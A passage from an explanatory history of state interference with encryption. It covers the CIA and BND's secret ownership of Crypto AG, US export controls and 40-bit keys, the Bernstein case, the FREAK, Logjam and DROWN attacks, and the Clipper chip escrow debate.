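In 1967 French and German intelligence offered to buy the company. The Americans eventually joined the Germans and shut out the French. On 4 June 1970 the BND took over the shares for 25 million Swiss francs, about $7 million, and eight days later it signed half of them over to the CIA. These were bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds them, so no register listed the owners. The Liechtenstein law firm that fronted for the owners did not know about the BND, and the German trustee company did not know about the CIA. If anyone asked too many questions about the ownership, the electronics company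 Siemens, which supplied technical advisers, could pose as the owner.

Owning Crypto AG gave the agencies more control than paying a firm to use a weak standard would have, as the NSA reportedly did later with Dual_EC_DRBG. They chose the chief executive, approved new products and called off a joint venture with an Australian firm whose encryption they could not break. They also kept Crypto AG's customers, which University of Warwick's *Operation Rubicon* puts at over sixty countries and other counts put at more than 120.

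### Machines that looked sound

The agencies called a machine "readable" if they could break its cipher. Hagelin's mechanical CX-52 was strong or weak depending on how the user set it up, and some settings made its pattern repeat quickly. Peter Jenks of the NSA designed a version with a much longer pattern that he could still predict. Crypto AG advertised it as an improvement, and customers ordered it in large numbers. The NSA and the CIA also agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals to give different customers different advice on safe use.

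Electronic machines made the deception easier. Their basic part was the shift register, a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, each bit moves one cell to the left, and the bit that drops off the end becomes output. The machine fills the empty cell on the right with the XOR of the bits from a few chosen cells. To encrypt a message, it XORs the message with the output.

A register of 16 cells can produce 65,535 bits before it repeats, and the output passes simple tests for randomness. But the 16 bits in the register are also its next 16 bits of output. An eavesdropper who knows the wiring and correctly guesses two eight-bit characters of a message can XOR them with the encrypted text to recover the register's contents, then calculate all the output that follows.

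Designers of real machines combined registers in more complicated ways to prevent this. Jenks found a combination that looked random from outside but that the NSA could break with specially built computers. The machines did not leak their keys, with the one known exception of a voice encryptor that hid the key at the start of each transmission. A suspicious buyer who opened one of the other machines would find only a cipher weaker than it needed to be, which could be an honest mistake.

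### Engineers who fixed the flaws

Most employees did not know who owned the company, and the skilled ones kept fixing weaknesses in its products. Peter Frutiger, the head of research and development, strengthened a voice encryptor after the Syrian army found a weakness in it, and the NSA could no longer read Syrian traffic. The chief executive dismissed him in March 1977. The NSA and the CIA opposed the dismissal because they thought Frutiger would be more dangerous as an angry former employee than as a difficult current one, and the NSA tried to find him another job without his knowledge. In 2020 Frutiger said that he had known everything, had cooperated with the agencies and had left for reasons of conscience.

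Jürg Spörndli, another engineer, found in February 1979 that 100 characters of known text were enough to break the HC-500 series, the firm's flagship. The NSA had meant the cipher to last twenty years, but Crypto AG had been selling the machines for only two, and more than 1,700 were already in use. Crypto Museum thinks Spörndli probably got the idea at a seminar by Martin Hellman, whose public research the NSA had wanted to stop. The agency sent a replacement cipher that was harder to break but that it could still read. Mengia Caflisch, a newly hired engineer, broke that one too, then designed a data encryptor that the NSA could not read at all. By the time the agency had a weaker chip ready, it was too late to stop the first fifty units. The partners allowed their sale because the buyers were banks.

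The owners then looked for a mathematician who could manage the engineers and was willing to deceive them. With help from Swedish intelligence they found Kjell-Ove Widman, a professor at Linköping, who worked for the company from 1980 to 1995. He replaced colleagues' strong ciphers with ones the agencies could read, and Crypto Museum reports that explaining why was the hardest part of his job. He was also good with customers. After the Falklands War of 1982, the Argentines discovered that Britain had read their messages, and they summoned him to Buenos Aires. He blamed an old voice scrambler and assured them that the HC-500 machines were unbreakable, and they kept buying from the company.

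### What the agencies learned, and who else could read it

By 1977 the NSA could read about 57% of the enciphered messages it intercepted, compared with an estimated 29% or less without Crypto AG. By the end of the decade it was reading 96% of the traffic from electronic machines whose design it or the Germans had influenced, but only 7% from new machines made by Gretag, a Swiss competitor that had refused to cooperate. According to the CIA history, Crypto AG accounted for roughly 40% of all the foreign communications that American codebreakers processed in the 1980s (cited in Daily Sabah, 2020). The agencies were measuring their own success, but the gap between 96% and 7% is too large for even considerable exaggeration to explain.

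Iran was the agencies' best source. In 1988 they decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages, between 80 and 90% of the total. During the 1989 invasion of Panama, decrypted traffic showed that General Manuel Noriega was hiding in the Vatican's embassy. According to Swissinfo, the intercepts also influenced the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979.

"Nobody but us" failed because others besides the owners could read the machines' messages. Egypt, Italy, Austria and Yugoslavia found weaknesses in their machines. According to Crypto Museum, the NSA refused to help Britain during the Falklands War, and GCHQ broke the Argentine ciphers with a method from the Dutch navy. Sweden, Denmark and France could also read some of the traffic. The Argentine navy had itself discovered the HC-500's weakness in 1979. It accepted the NSA's repair, but it mainly wanted to read its neighbours' messages and for Crypto AG not to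 warn them.

### The arrest of Hans Bühler

Hans Bühler, one of the firm's top salesmen, flew to Tehran in March 1992, and the Iranians held him for about nine months on accusations that included spying and bribery. He did not know that two spy agencies owned the company. The Iranians never mentioned rigged machines, and the CIA later concluded that they had probably taken him to trade for an Iranian whom the Swiss had arrested.

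Iran set bail at $1 million. The CIA agreed to pay half, but the White House overruled it the next day, and the BND secretly paid the whole sum. Bühler came home in January 1993, badly traumatised. Crypto AG dismissed him two months later, though the owners would again have preferred to keep him. In March 1994 he said on Swiss and Austrian television that the BND was behind the company. Crypto AG settled with him for 250,000 francs, and he later came under a restraining order.

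The affair frightened the Germans, who were also short of money and uneasy about spying on their European partners. The NSA had been removing NATO members such as Italy, Spain and Belgium from the list of countries allowed secure machines, and the BND opposed these removals. In June 1994 the CIA became the company's sole owner after paying $17.1 million. The CIA broke up the company in 2018 and sold the international business to Andreas Linde, a Swedish entrepreneur who may not have known about the agency's role.

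### What the Swiss government knew

German, American and Swiss journalists published the story in February 2020, and the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight delegation (GPDel) opened an inquiry two days later. The delegation found that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that the BND and the CIA owned Crypto AG and that the firm exported machines with weak encryption. The service collected technical details so that it could break the ciphers itself, and later did so with American consent.

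Only the head of the service and one or two others knew at any time. When the federal police investigated Bühler's claims in 1994, the service told them it had no sign that foreign agencies were behind the firm. The committee found no evidence that the service had told any defence minister the truth before 2019. According to the CIA history, a member of parliament on Crypto AG's board told the minister of the 1990s, but the minister told the committee he had no memory of this, and the committee could not settle the matter. In 2017 the director of the successor service refused to accept a written note on the subject.

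The committee concluded that the cooperation was lawful, because Swiss law lets the service work with a foreign agency to spy abroad through a Swiss company. It also found that Switzerland shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did, and that ministers should have made the decision to cooperate. Foreign governments had trusted the machines partly because Switzerland was neutral.

### For and against

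The CIA history calls the operation "the intelligence coup of the century" and notes that foreign governments were paying to have their secrets read. Such agencies exist to spy on other governments, and this method did not affect the ciphers that ordinary people used. Philippe Bauer, a member of the Swiss inquiry, called the operation a service to his country, and according to Swissinfo the intercepts helped Switzerland when Libya was holding Swiss hostages. The machines also protected customers from eavesdroppers who could not break their ciphers.

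One objection concerns what the owners did with the intelligence they gathered. The South American dictatorships that ran Operation Condor, a joint campaign against their opponents, used Crypto AG machines. The National Security Archive's *CIA's Minerva Secret* (2020) asks how much American officials knew about atrocities in Argentina and the murder of the Chilean exile Orlando Letelier. An agency that acts on such knowledge may reveal its source. *Cryptography and the Global South*, by Dover and Aldrich, uses the term "information imperialism" because poorer countries could seldom build their own machines or check the ones they bought.

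The secret ownership also weakened oversight. The BND was reluctant to tell politicians about the purchase, and it later used Crypto AG's profits to pay for other operations, which gave it money that parliament had not approved.

The loss of trust mostly hurt people who had not taken part in the deception. After a cabinet meeting in December 2019, the Swiss economics ministry suspended the successor firms' general export licences, apparently to avoid bad press when the story broke. The GPDel considered the suspension unjustified. In July 2020, five months after the disclosures, Linde's company announced that it would lay off 83 of its 85 employees. The spied-on governments said very little. Swissinfo suggests that complaining would have meant admitting their own negligence.

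### Why published suspicions changed so little

The Swiss police had the correct answer in 1977. The firm's former head of research told them that German and American intelligence owned it and ordered the weaknesses. Later accusations were public:

| Year | What came out | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1977 | Former research chief informs the police | Army specialists take until 1982 to obtain a machine, then cannot prove or disprove tampering |
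| 1994 | Bühler names the BND on television | Police interview him and 20 others but cannot identify the owners |
| 1995 | *The Baltimore Sun* reports minutes of a 1975 meeting that an NSA cryptographer attended | Crypto AG blames "disgruntled employees" |
| 1996 | *Der Spiegel* reports NSA and German influence on the ciphers | Operation continues |
| 2020 | Journalists report on the CIA and BND histories | Parliamentary inquiry, two years after the CIA has left |

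Each time, the accusers could not prove who owned Crypto AG or that any flaws were intentional. The police traced the ownership only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with German money in it. The army's specialists found that the circuits in one machine did not match the manual, which was suspicious but not conclusive. Customers who stopped trusting Crypto AG had few other suppliers. Egypt switched to the Austrian firm Mils, which Western intelligence also controlled, and Crypto AG used price cuts and smear campaigns to keep others from moving to Gretag. The Swiss officials who could have confirmed the accusations were using the intercepts.

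Disclosure depended on a leak of the owners' own records and came too late to protect any customer. Open research did more to limit the operation while it was running. By the late 1980s the NSA was finding it hard to design ciphers that it could read but that would survive academic scrutiny, and foreign governments were learning what to look for from the public debate over public-key cryptography. Some, such as Iraq, began to build their own machines.

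Switzerland got secure machines from Crypto AG. Hagelin had insisted on this, and Swiss specialists could test and influence the designs. The GPDel concluded that a government needs its own cryptographers and a domestic supplier, though a domestic supplier does not guarantee secure equipment. Another Swiss manufacturer had sold insecure equipment to the federal administration, including its intelligence services. Swiss television identified the company as Omnisec, which, according to Crypto Museum, also belonged to the CIA.

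## Export controls on encryption software in the 1990s

The CIA and the BND had to buy Crypto AG in secret to decide what it sold abroad. The US government could openly control what American software firms exported, because they needed a licence to export strong encryption. For most of the 1990s, ordinary software for export could use keys of only 40 bits, and by 1996 a student could break one in eight days. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000. But web software continued to support the weak encryption, and in 2015 and 2016 researchers found that this still exposed a large share of the internet's secure servers to attack.

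### Encryption as a munition

American law treated encryption software as a weapon. The US Munitions List, which the State Department maintained under the Arms Export Control Act, covered any software that could keep information secret. The fullest account of how this worked is the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which a committee of experts wrote at Congress's request.

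The committee compared the Munitions List with the Commerce Department's list of goods that have both civilian and military uses. Commerce had to decide on a licence within 120 days, could refuse only on specific grounds, and had to consider whether foreign firms already sold something equivalent. Exporters could challenge its decisions before a judge. For items on the Munitions List, the State Department could take as long as it liked and refuse a licence because the export was against the national interest, and no court could review the decision.

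The State Department issued the licences, but companies negotiated with the NSA. A firm usually showed the agency its design before applying, and the two discussed what the firm would have to change. Officials and companies described the process differently, though both accounts were probably accurate. Officials told the committee that they approved nearly all applications, usually within a few weeks. Companies answered that they did not apply for products the NSA had already told them would fail, and that the official figures left out the time spent negotiating.

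The NSA would not promise to approve a product that did not yet exist. The reasons for a refusal could be classified, and there was no independent body to appeal to. Cautious firms therefore stayed well inside the limits and left out features they wanted to sell, so the controls shaped products even when nobody applied for a licence. One firm removed all the cryptography from a product, even the functions for checking a user's identity, which it could have exported freely. The government also controlled programs that had no encryption but let customers plug in their own, although the regulations did not mention such programs. Some companies would speak to the committee only in confidence because they feared that criticism would count against their next application.

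The rules had exceptions for products made only for banking, which could use encryption of any strength, and for the foreign offices of American companies, which could usually get a licence for strong products. But the second exception depended on who owned the office. Intruders broke into a multinational's customer support offices in China and apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but export rules had hampered its use there because a Chinese company owned the site.

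### The 40-bit limit

In 1992 the government agreed with a software trade association to treat some mass-market programs more leniently. A program would go on the Commerce list if it used RC2 or RC4, two ciphers from the company RSA Data Security, with 40-bit keys. The committee found no analysis behind the 40-bit figure and concluded that it was most likely a political compromise. The State Department published the detailed conditions in a newsletter, so it could change them without asking for public comment. One condition limited the public-key methods used for key exchange to 512 bits, which caused security problems two decades later.

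In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, took up a public challenge to decrypt a made-up order sent to Netscape's online shop. About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers found the key in eight days, after trying slightly more than half of the 1.1 trillion possible keys. In January 1996 an MIT undergraduate did the same in eight days on a single graphics computer that cost $83,000. It tested about 830,000 keys a second, so trying every key would have taken 15 days.

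Doligez's network of more than a hundred computers must have run at about the same speed as the MIT machine, so within about half a year one computer could do the same work. If the MIT machine lasted three years, it could find about 140 keys, at roughly $600 each. That was too much to pay to read one mail order, but little to pay to see a competitor's bid on a large contract. For only the NSA to be able to break exported encryption, the limit would have had to be far above 40 bits.

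### Why Americans got the weak version too

No law limited the encryption that companies could sell inside the United States. Netscape sold a boxed version of its browser with keys of up to 128 bits, but limited the free download to 40 bits because people abroad could get it. Far more Americans used the download. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the committee expected many would not.

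Writing a second version of a program with a longer key cost little, but manufacturing, marketing and supporting two versions cost much more. American information technology firms made about half of their sales abroad, and customers with offices in several countries wanted software that worked the same way in all of them. The committee concluded that the controls pushed large firms towards a "lowest common denominator" that they could sell everywhere. The FBI also told the committee that the controls might well have held back sales of encryption in the United States.

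### Lotus Notes and the NSA's 24 bits

The international edition of Lotus Notes, a program companies used for email and shared documents, was limited to 40-bit keys. In January 1996 Lotus announced a new edition that gave foreign customers 64-bit keys. The NSA could read 24 bits of each key, which left it 40 bits to break, as before.

The company's explanation appears in *Re: Lotus Notes* (1996), a mailing list post. For each key used to keep data confidential, Lotus Notes generated 64 random bits. It then encrypted 24 of them with a public RSA key supplied by the US government and attached the result to the encrypted data as a "Workfactor Reduction Field". The NSA held the matching private key. Cordian (1998) quotes a later description that openly states that the government "only has to break a 40-bit key space".

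The NSA already knew 24 bits of the key, so it had 2⁴⁰ possible keys to try, while anyone else had 2⁶⁴, about 16.8 million (2²⁴) times as many. The table shows how long a full search would take at the speeds of the MIT student's computer and the machine the Electronic Frontier Foundation built in 1998.

| Who is searching | Keys to try | At 830,000 keys a second | At 90 billion keys a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
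| The NSA | 1.1 × 10¹² | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| Anyone else | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 700,000 years | 6.5 years |

Foreign customers were therefore much safer from thieves than they had been with 40 bits, but no safer from the NSA. The North American edition had no such field. The scheme's weakness was that all international customers depended on one private key. A foreign intelligence service that stole that key from the NSA could have run the same 12-second search.

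Lotus disclosed the arrangement and made clear that it opposed the regulations behind it, but some customers missed the announcement. Adam Back, a cryptographer who reverse-engineered Notes, found that the NSA's key was named "Big Brother". He also recalled that a government, Sweden's as far as he could remember, had adopted Notes for its email and only later realised that the encryption gave much less protection against the NSA than against others.

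### PGP and the meaning of "export"

Programmers who gave their software away could ignore the licensing system that companies had to deal with to sell abroad. In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let individuals encrypt their email and files. It soon spread abroad over the internet, and by 1993 Zimmermann faced a federal investigation for possible export violations, according to Blue Owl Group's *From PGP To ChatGPT*. The government dropped the investigation in early 1996 without charging him. *NRC crypto breifing* (Decius, 1996) describes a talk on the National Research Council's report at which an audience member asked about the State Department's "GROSS FAILURE" to prosecute.

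A prosecutor would have had to show that putting a program on the internet was an export. The committee could find no formal document establishing who the exporter was if an American uploaded the program and a German downloaded it. In a 1994 letter, the State Department suggested that a site could stay within the law by keeping the software in a directory whose name changed every few minutes, next to a notice that it was only for use in the United States and Canada.

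Printed programs raised another difficulty, because a foreign reader could type them into a computer. In 1994 officials ruled that anyone could export Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which contained complete encryption programs, but that a diskette with the same programs needed a licence.

### The National Research Council's compromise

The committee published its report on 30 May 1996. Thirteen of its 16 members had security clearances and had seen the classified evidence, and they concluded that the public could debate encryption policy without it. The committee opposed any ban on encryption within the United States and recommended that export controls "be progressively relaxed but not eliminated".

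The committee's main proposal was to make products with 56-bit DES easy to export. In return, companies would give the government their full technical specifications in confidence, including source code if necessary. The committee thought that strong encryption would spread whatever the government did, and that the remaining controls would "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adjust. It also argued that tight controls could harm the agencies, because if foreign firms took over the market, the US government would have less influence over which encryption products people used and would know less about how they worked.

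The National Research Council expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade, since only very well-funded organisations could afford to search 56-bit keys. But only two and a half years after the MIT student's demonstration, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had a machine about 108,000 times as fast as his computer. That more than made up for the 16 extra bits, so the machine could find a DES key faster than he had found a 40-bit one.

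The committee could not determine how much the export controls cost American businesses. Estimates of the affected market ranged from a few hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions, depending on whether they included only security products or every program that might contain encryption.

### *Bernstein v. United States*

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. He wanted to publish it and discuss it at open meetings, but the State Department required him to get a licence first. In February 1995 he sued, arguing that this requirement violated his right to free speech. The government changed the rules twice while the courts were considering them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

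In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel of the federal district court became the first judge to hold that source code, the form in which programmers write and read programs, counts as speech. In December she ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning it stopped people from speaking until an official gave permission. Just before that ruling, President Clinton had moved non-military encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department, but exporters of strong encryption still needed a licence. Bernstein added Commerce to his lawsuit, and in August 1997 Patel struck down the new rules as well, though she suspended her order while the government appealed.

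A three-judge appeals panel upheld Patel's decision in May 1999 by two votes to one. That September the court's judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and Chief Judge Hug's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew the May opinion. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the Commerce Department created an exemption for publicly available source code (IT Law Wiki, *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*). It also loosened the rules for mass-market software. The appeals court sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but in 2003 she ruled that he lacked standing to sue, which requires a concrete injury.

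The lawsuit probably helped change the policy, but it set little binding precedent. The withdrawn opinion has no force, and other courts do not have to follow one trial judge's rulings. Even one of the two judges who sided with Bernstein in May 1999 acknowledged the dissenter's point that source code also controls computers and in that respect is not protected speech. The case is therefore a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests for challenging the 2026 controls on AI models.

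### FREAK, Logjam and DROWN

When a browser opens a secure connection, it sends the server a list of the encryption methods it supports, and the server chooses one. In the 1990s this allowed an American server to communicate with a foreign browser that had only "export-grade" methods. After 2000 hardly anyone needed these methods, but many servers kept accepting them. David Adrian of the University of Michigan told Threatpost (2016) that his team was surprised because "we didn't think anyone supported export-grade crypto".

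In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controls part of the network between browser and server changes the browser's request into one for export-grade RSA, and the server replies with a 512-bit key. The browser should reject a weak key it did not ask for, but several major browsers accepted it because of a bug. The attacker then factors a 512-bit number to find the private key, which took 7 to 11 hours on rented computers and cost about $100. Many servers kept the same key for days, so the attacker could use it to impersonate the website. The researchers demonstrated this on the NSA's own public site.

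Logjam, which followed in May, used the 512-bit version of Diffie and Hellman's key exchange. The flaw was in the protocol that all browsers used, so the attack did not need a browser bug. Most of the work in breaking such an exchange depends only on a large prime number that the server has chosen, so an attacker can do it in advance. Adrian, Halderman and colleagues found in *Imperfect forward secrecy* that 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same prime. After a week of calculation on that prime, they could break any connection in about a minute.

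DROWN, an attack disclosed in March 2016, worked even against an up-to-date browser and server if another machine, such as an old mail server, used the same private key and still accepted SSLv2, a protocol from the mid-1990s. The attacker records about a thousand modern connections and sends altered copies of their encrypted keys to the old machine, which replies each time with a message protected by only 40 secret bits. By trying the possible values of those bits, the attacker can tell whether the altered copy decrypted to something in the right format. This narrows down what the original key could have been, and after about 40,000 attempts the attacker can read one of the thousand connections.

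In *DROWN*, Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016) ran a computation equal to about a thousand full searches for a 40-bit key. It took under eight hours on rented computers and cost $440. At the speed of the MIT student's machine, it would have taken 43 years.

| Attack | What was left over | Share of the million most popular sites at risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FREAK | 512-bit RSA | 9.5% |
| Logjam | 512-bit Diffie-Hellman | 8.4% |
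| DROWN | 40-bit ciphers in SSLv2 | 25% |

Less popular sites were often more vulnerable. DigiCert (2015), a company that sells website certificates, reported that FREAK affected 36.7% of sites with certificates that browsers trust. Aviram and colleagues found that only 17% of secure web servers still accepted SSLv2, but 33% were open to DROWN because many shared a key with a machine that accepted it.

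These figures measure exposure, not theft, and the DROWN researchers had no reason to think that anyone had used their attack before they published it. Software makers and site operators share the blame, since they had fifteen years to remove the old options. They acted quickly once they knew of the danger. According to Threatpost, the share of servers accepting export-grade RSA fell from 37% to single digits in less than a year and a half. But the options existed only because of the export rules, and in 2015 they endangered people including Americans, whose communications the rules were never meant to weaken.

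### Did the controls fail?

*Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley, 2019) argues that the two sides of the 1990s encryption debate never settled their disagreement, so the same argument came back in the 2010s. It disputes the usual account, in which the public rejected the Clipper chip, a government design for encryption with built-in access, PGP spread over the internet, Clinton took encryption off the Munitions List, and free technology won. There was also plenty of evidence at the time that export controls were failing to contain encryption. By March 1996 the security firm Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, many of them foreign.

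The National Research Council's committee understood the controls as an attempt to delay the spread of encryption, not to stop it permanently, and found that they had meaningfully slowed its spread abroad. Most of the foreign products were separate security programs, which people seldom bothered to use. Several that the committee examined were also badly designed, including a British one that accepted a single-character key. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption built in. American companies dominated the market for general-purpose software, so restricting their exports affected almost everyone who used it abroad.

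On this view, the controls gave the agencies a delay of most of a decade, from the first mass-market encryption around 1990 to the relaxation of 2000. It is hard to say how much of the delay the controls caused. Few Americans used encryption either, although they could legally buy any kind, and the committee thought lack of interest was probably part of the reason both at home and abroad. The delay did little against the most important targets, because major powers designed their own ciphers. It was most useful against smaller governments and companies that relied on American software, but the controls also left everyone else who used that software with weaker protection.

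Whittaker (2024), the president of the encrypted messaging app Signal, objects to the story of victory for a different reason in *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*. She considers the end of the controls a real but narrow win because it let companies decide whose data to encrypt, and most chose to protect payments and leave private messages readable. In 1997 the Clinton administration had endorsed advertising as the way to pay for the internet and put no limits on how companies collected personal data, which gave them a good reason to keep messages readable. Whittaker gives the example of Jessica Burgess, a Nebraska mother who went to prison for helping her daughter get an abortion. Much of the evidence came from unencrypted Facebook messages that Meta had handed to the police.

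Whittaker argues that the removal of the export controls should have come with other measures, such as limits on what companies may collect. Keeping the controls would not have protected Burgess, and she does not suggest that it would. She also suspects that the agencies gave way on encryption because they expected to get the same information from the companies, though she admits she has "no hard proof".

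## The Clipper chip and later demands for government access

Export controls slowed the spread of strong encryption, but they gave the police no way to read the messages of criminals who already had it. To give them one, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip in April 1993. The chip would encrypt telephone calls with a strong cipher designed by the NSA, and the government would keep a copy of the key to every chip. Companies could freely export products containing the chip. Only AT&T built a complete product around the system, and the government had given up on it by the end of the decade. Other governments have since made similar demands, and a British tribunal has yet to decide whether one of them, an order to Apple, is lawful.

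### AT&T changes its telephone

In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600D, a device that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011), who was a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, writes that the government worried criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly designed a replacement for the device's encryption. Officials persuaded AT&T to adopt the replacement and agreed to buy a significant quantity of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the DES models, and they soon disappeared from the market.

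AT&T had already announced a product and withdrew it at the government's request, which is clear evidence of influence over a company. AT&T also gained a large customer from the arrangement.

### One call and one wiretap

Suppose Ann calls Ben and both have the new device. The devices first agree on a session key, which is used only for this call. Each displays four characters calculated from the key, and Ann and Ben read them aloud to check that nobody is intercepting the call by using a separate key with each of them. The chips then encrypt the conversation with Skipjack, the NSA's secret cipher.

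Before Ben's chip will decrypt anything, it must receive a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. Ann's chip builds the field from three parts:

- the chip's serial number (32 bits)
- the session key (80 bits), encrypted with a "unit key" that belongs to Ann's chip alone
- a checksum (16 bits), a short number calculated from other data so that the receiving chip can detect a wrong field

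The chip then encrypts all three with a "family key", which is the same in every chip.

If the police have a court order to tap Ann's line, they record the call together with the access field. They decrypt the field with the family key, read the serial number, and send it to two escrow agents, which each hold one share of Ann's unit key. Schneier lists NIST as one of the agents and says the Justice Department holds the family key. The police combine the two shares by XOR, an operation also used in DES, to get the unit key. They use the unit key to decrypt the session key, and the session key to decrypt the call.

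Neither agent could listen alone. If a unit key began with 1011, one agent might hold 0110 and the other 1101. The agent with 0110 would learn nothing about the key, because every possible key could be produced by combining 0110 with some second share. But once the police combined the shares, they had a key that worked for every call from Ann's device, including calls recorded before the court order or after it ran out. Only rules and supervision could stop them from using it again.

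### The argument over Clipper

The government wanted to preserve wiretaps for criminal investigations. In 1992 an FBI unit had warned that within three years no more than 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible, and in the worst case all might become useless. Officials also offered the public better encryption than it had. Skipjack's keys had 80 bits, compared with 56 for DES, so trying every key would take 16.8 million times as long. The machine that broke DES in 1998 would have needed more than 400,000 years to try every Skipjack key.

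NIST (1994) argued that most Americans using telephones and fax machines had "minimal privacy protection", and that companies were free to adopt the chip or not. The point about privacy was fair, since ordinary callers had no encryption and the chip would have protected them from everyone except the government. But voluntary adoption weakened the case for the chip as a tool against criminals, who could choose a product without escrow. Making the chip compulsory would have broken the government's assurance that companies had a choice. The administration instead relied on export rules to push companies towards escrow.

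Researchers also asked how the government would protect a database of everyone's keys, and why anyone should trust a cipher they could not examine. Martin Hellman complained that the government wanted everyone to put their eggs in the Clipper basket "when it hadn't yet been woven". Foley notes that Dorothy Denning was the one prominent researcher who supported the chip in public, and that she "took a huge amount of heat for it".

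Some industry leaders agreed to make or sell Clipper-compatible products because they expected escrow to open an export market. But they would have had to put a special chip in every product just as software encryption was becoming almost free. Blaze thinks buyers would have rejected these products even if they had trusted the government and the chip had worked perfectly.

### Sixteen bits

The chip did not work perfectly. After Blaze and a colleague published a neutral summary of an NSA briefing, the agency invited him to its headquarters, gave him samples of Tessera, a plug-in computer card whose chip used the same escrow system, and agreed that he could publish his findings. He wanted to know how the system stopped people from using Skipjack without sending a working access field.

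Ben's chip cannot check most of the field it receives. Without Ann's unit key, it cannot tell whether the encrypted session key inside is genuine, so it relies on the checksum. Blaze found that this check stopped the obvious tricks. The chip rejected a field if he changed a single bit or if the field came from a call with a different session key.

But a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so about one in every 65,536 made-up fields would pass by chance. A user could have a chip test made-up fields until it accepted one, then send that one to the other party. The call would still be encrypted with Skipjack's full 80-bit key, but the police would find nothing useful in the field.

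The designers had little room for a longer checksum. The three parts of the field add up to exactly 128 bits, or two of the 64-bit blocks that Skipjack encrypts. A 32-bit checksum would have raised the number of attempts to about 4.3 billion, but it would have lengthened the field.

Secrecy helped the flaw survive until the product was on sale. The NSA had told researchers how long the checksum was but not what it covered or how the chip used it, so they could not judge whether 16 bits were enough. Blaze found out by experimenting on a device, without any classified information, but he got the device only after AT&T had committed itself to the design. Outsiders could at least study the published tables for DES. The agency deserves credit for letting Blaze publish, but it could have received the same advice earlier if it had published the design.

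*The New York Times* reported the flaw at the top of its front page. Some AT&T executives could not understand why an employee would publish a flaw in the company's own product, but the managers of Bell Laboratories defended him. NIST replied that the system had met its basic design goal. That was partly true, because the flaw did not expose honest users to eavesdroppers, and a criminal with the skill to exploit it could more easily have used other software.

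Schneier describes another weakness that could have damaged criminal cases. Ann could send Ben's access field when she called Carol. Carol's phone would accept it, and police who decrypted it would conclude that Ben had made the call. Any defendant could therefore claim in court that someone else had used his access field, even if this had never happened.

### From escrow to key recovery

After Clipper failed, the administration tried several versions of the idea under the name "key recovery". Private companies could now hold the keys, as long as the government could get them on demand. In May 1997 eleven cryptographers and security researchers, including Blaze, Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, assessed what any such system would require. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997) covered only risk and cost, leaving aside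 the political question of whether the government should have access.

They first rebutted the claim that businesses wanted key recovery anyway. A company may need a spare key to its stored files in case an employee leaves or forgets a password, but it doesn't need one for a telephone call, because if the key is lost the two people can call again. Businesses also have no reason to hide the recovery of a key from its owner. The government wanted to obtain keys to calls as well as files, within two hours at any time of day, without the owner's knowledge.

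In those two hours a recovery agent would have to confirm that a request came from a real police officer, check the court order, the target and the dates, find the right key, send it securely and keep a record. The United States alone had more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies that might make requests. Officers would have to prove their identity electronically, so a thief who stole one officer's signature key could use it to request many other people's keys. Splitting keys between agents, as Clipper did, would at least double the agents' costs, and somebody would still end up with a complete key.

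The researchers wrote that nobody knew how to build secure key recovery at this scale, and that allowing a day instead of two hours would not change this. They did not prove that it was impossible. Blaze told reporters that key recovery took something "we know how to do essentially for free" and made it expensive (Nextgov's *Experts pan administration's key-recovery infrastructure* (1997)). The government dropped the idea around 2000, when it relaxed the export rules.

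Police wiretaps continued to work. In 2010 American investigators met encryption in six of 3,194 wiretap cases, and it did not stop them from getting the evidence in any of the six. Blaze argues that this is because almost everything people encrypt is also readable somewhere on a computer, where investigators with a warrant can get it. The figures have limits, since investigators may not bother to tap a line they expect to be encrypted, and few people used encrypted messaging apps in 2010. But they are very far from what the FBI predicted in 1992.

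### The debate returns in 2015

By 2015 many messages and phones were encrypted in a way the provider could not undo. James Comey, the FBI's director, asked companies to build in a "front door" for court orders, and the British prime minister, David Cameron, said there should be no means of communication that the authorities could not read. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), written by the group behind the 1997 report and four new colleagues, concluded that built-in access would do even more damage than it would have done twenty years earlier.

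One reason was that security practice had changed. Many services had adopted forward secrecy, in which each session uses a new key that is deleted afterwards. A thief who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages, because the keys no longer exist. Any system that lets the police read last year's messages has to keep something that can decrypt them, and a thief could steal it. Many services also used a single key both to hide a message and to prove who sent it. Police with a copy of that key could forge messages as well as read them, so defendants could also argue in court that the messages were forged.

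Built-in access would also make systems more complicated and therefore more prone to flaws. These flaws would be harder to find than most, because a feature meant for secret use is difficult to test openly. "Keys Under Doormats" treats jurisdiction as an even greater obstacle. If the United States could demand access to an app, so could Britain, China and Russia, and somebody would have to decide which governments to trust.

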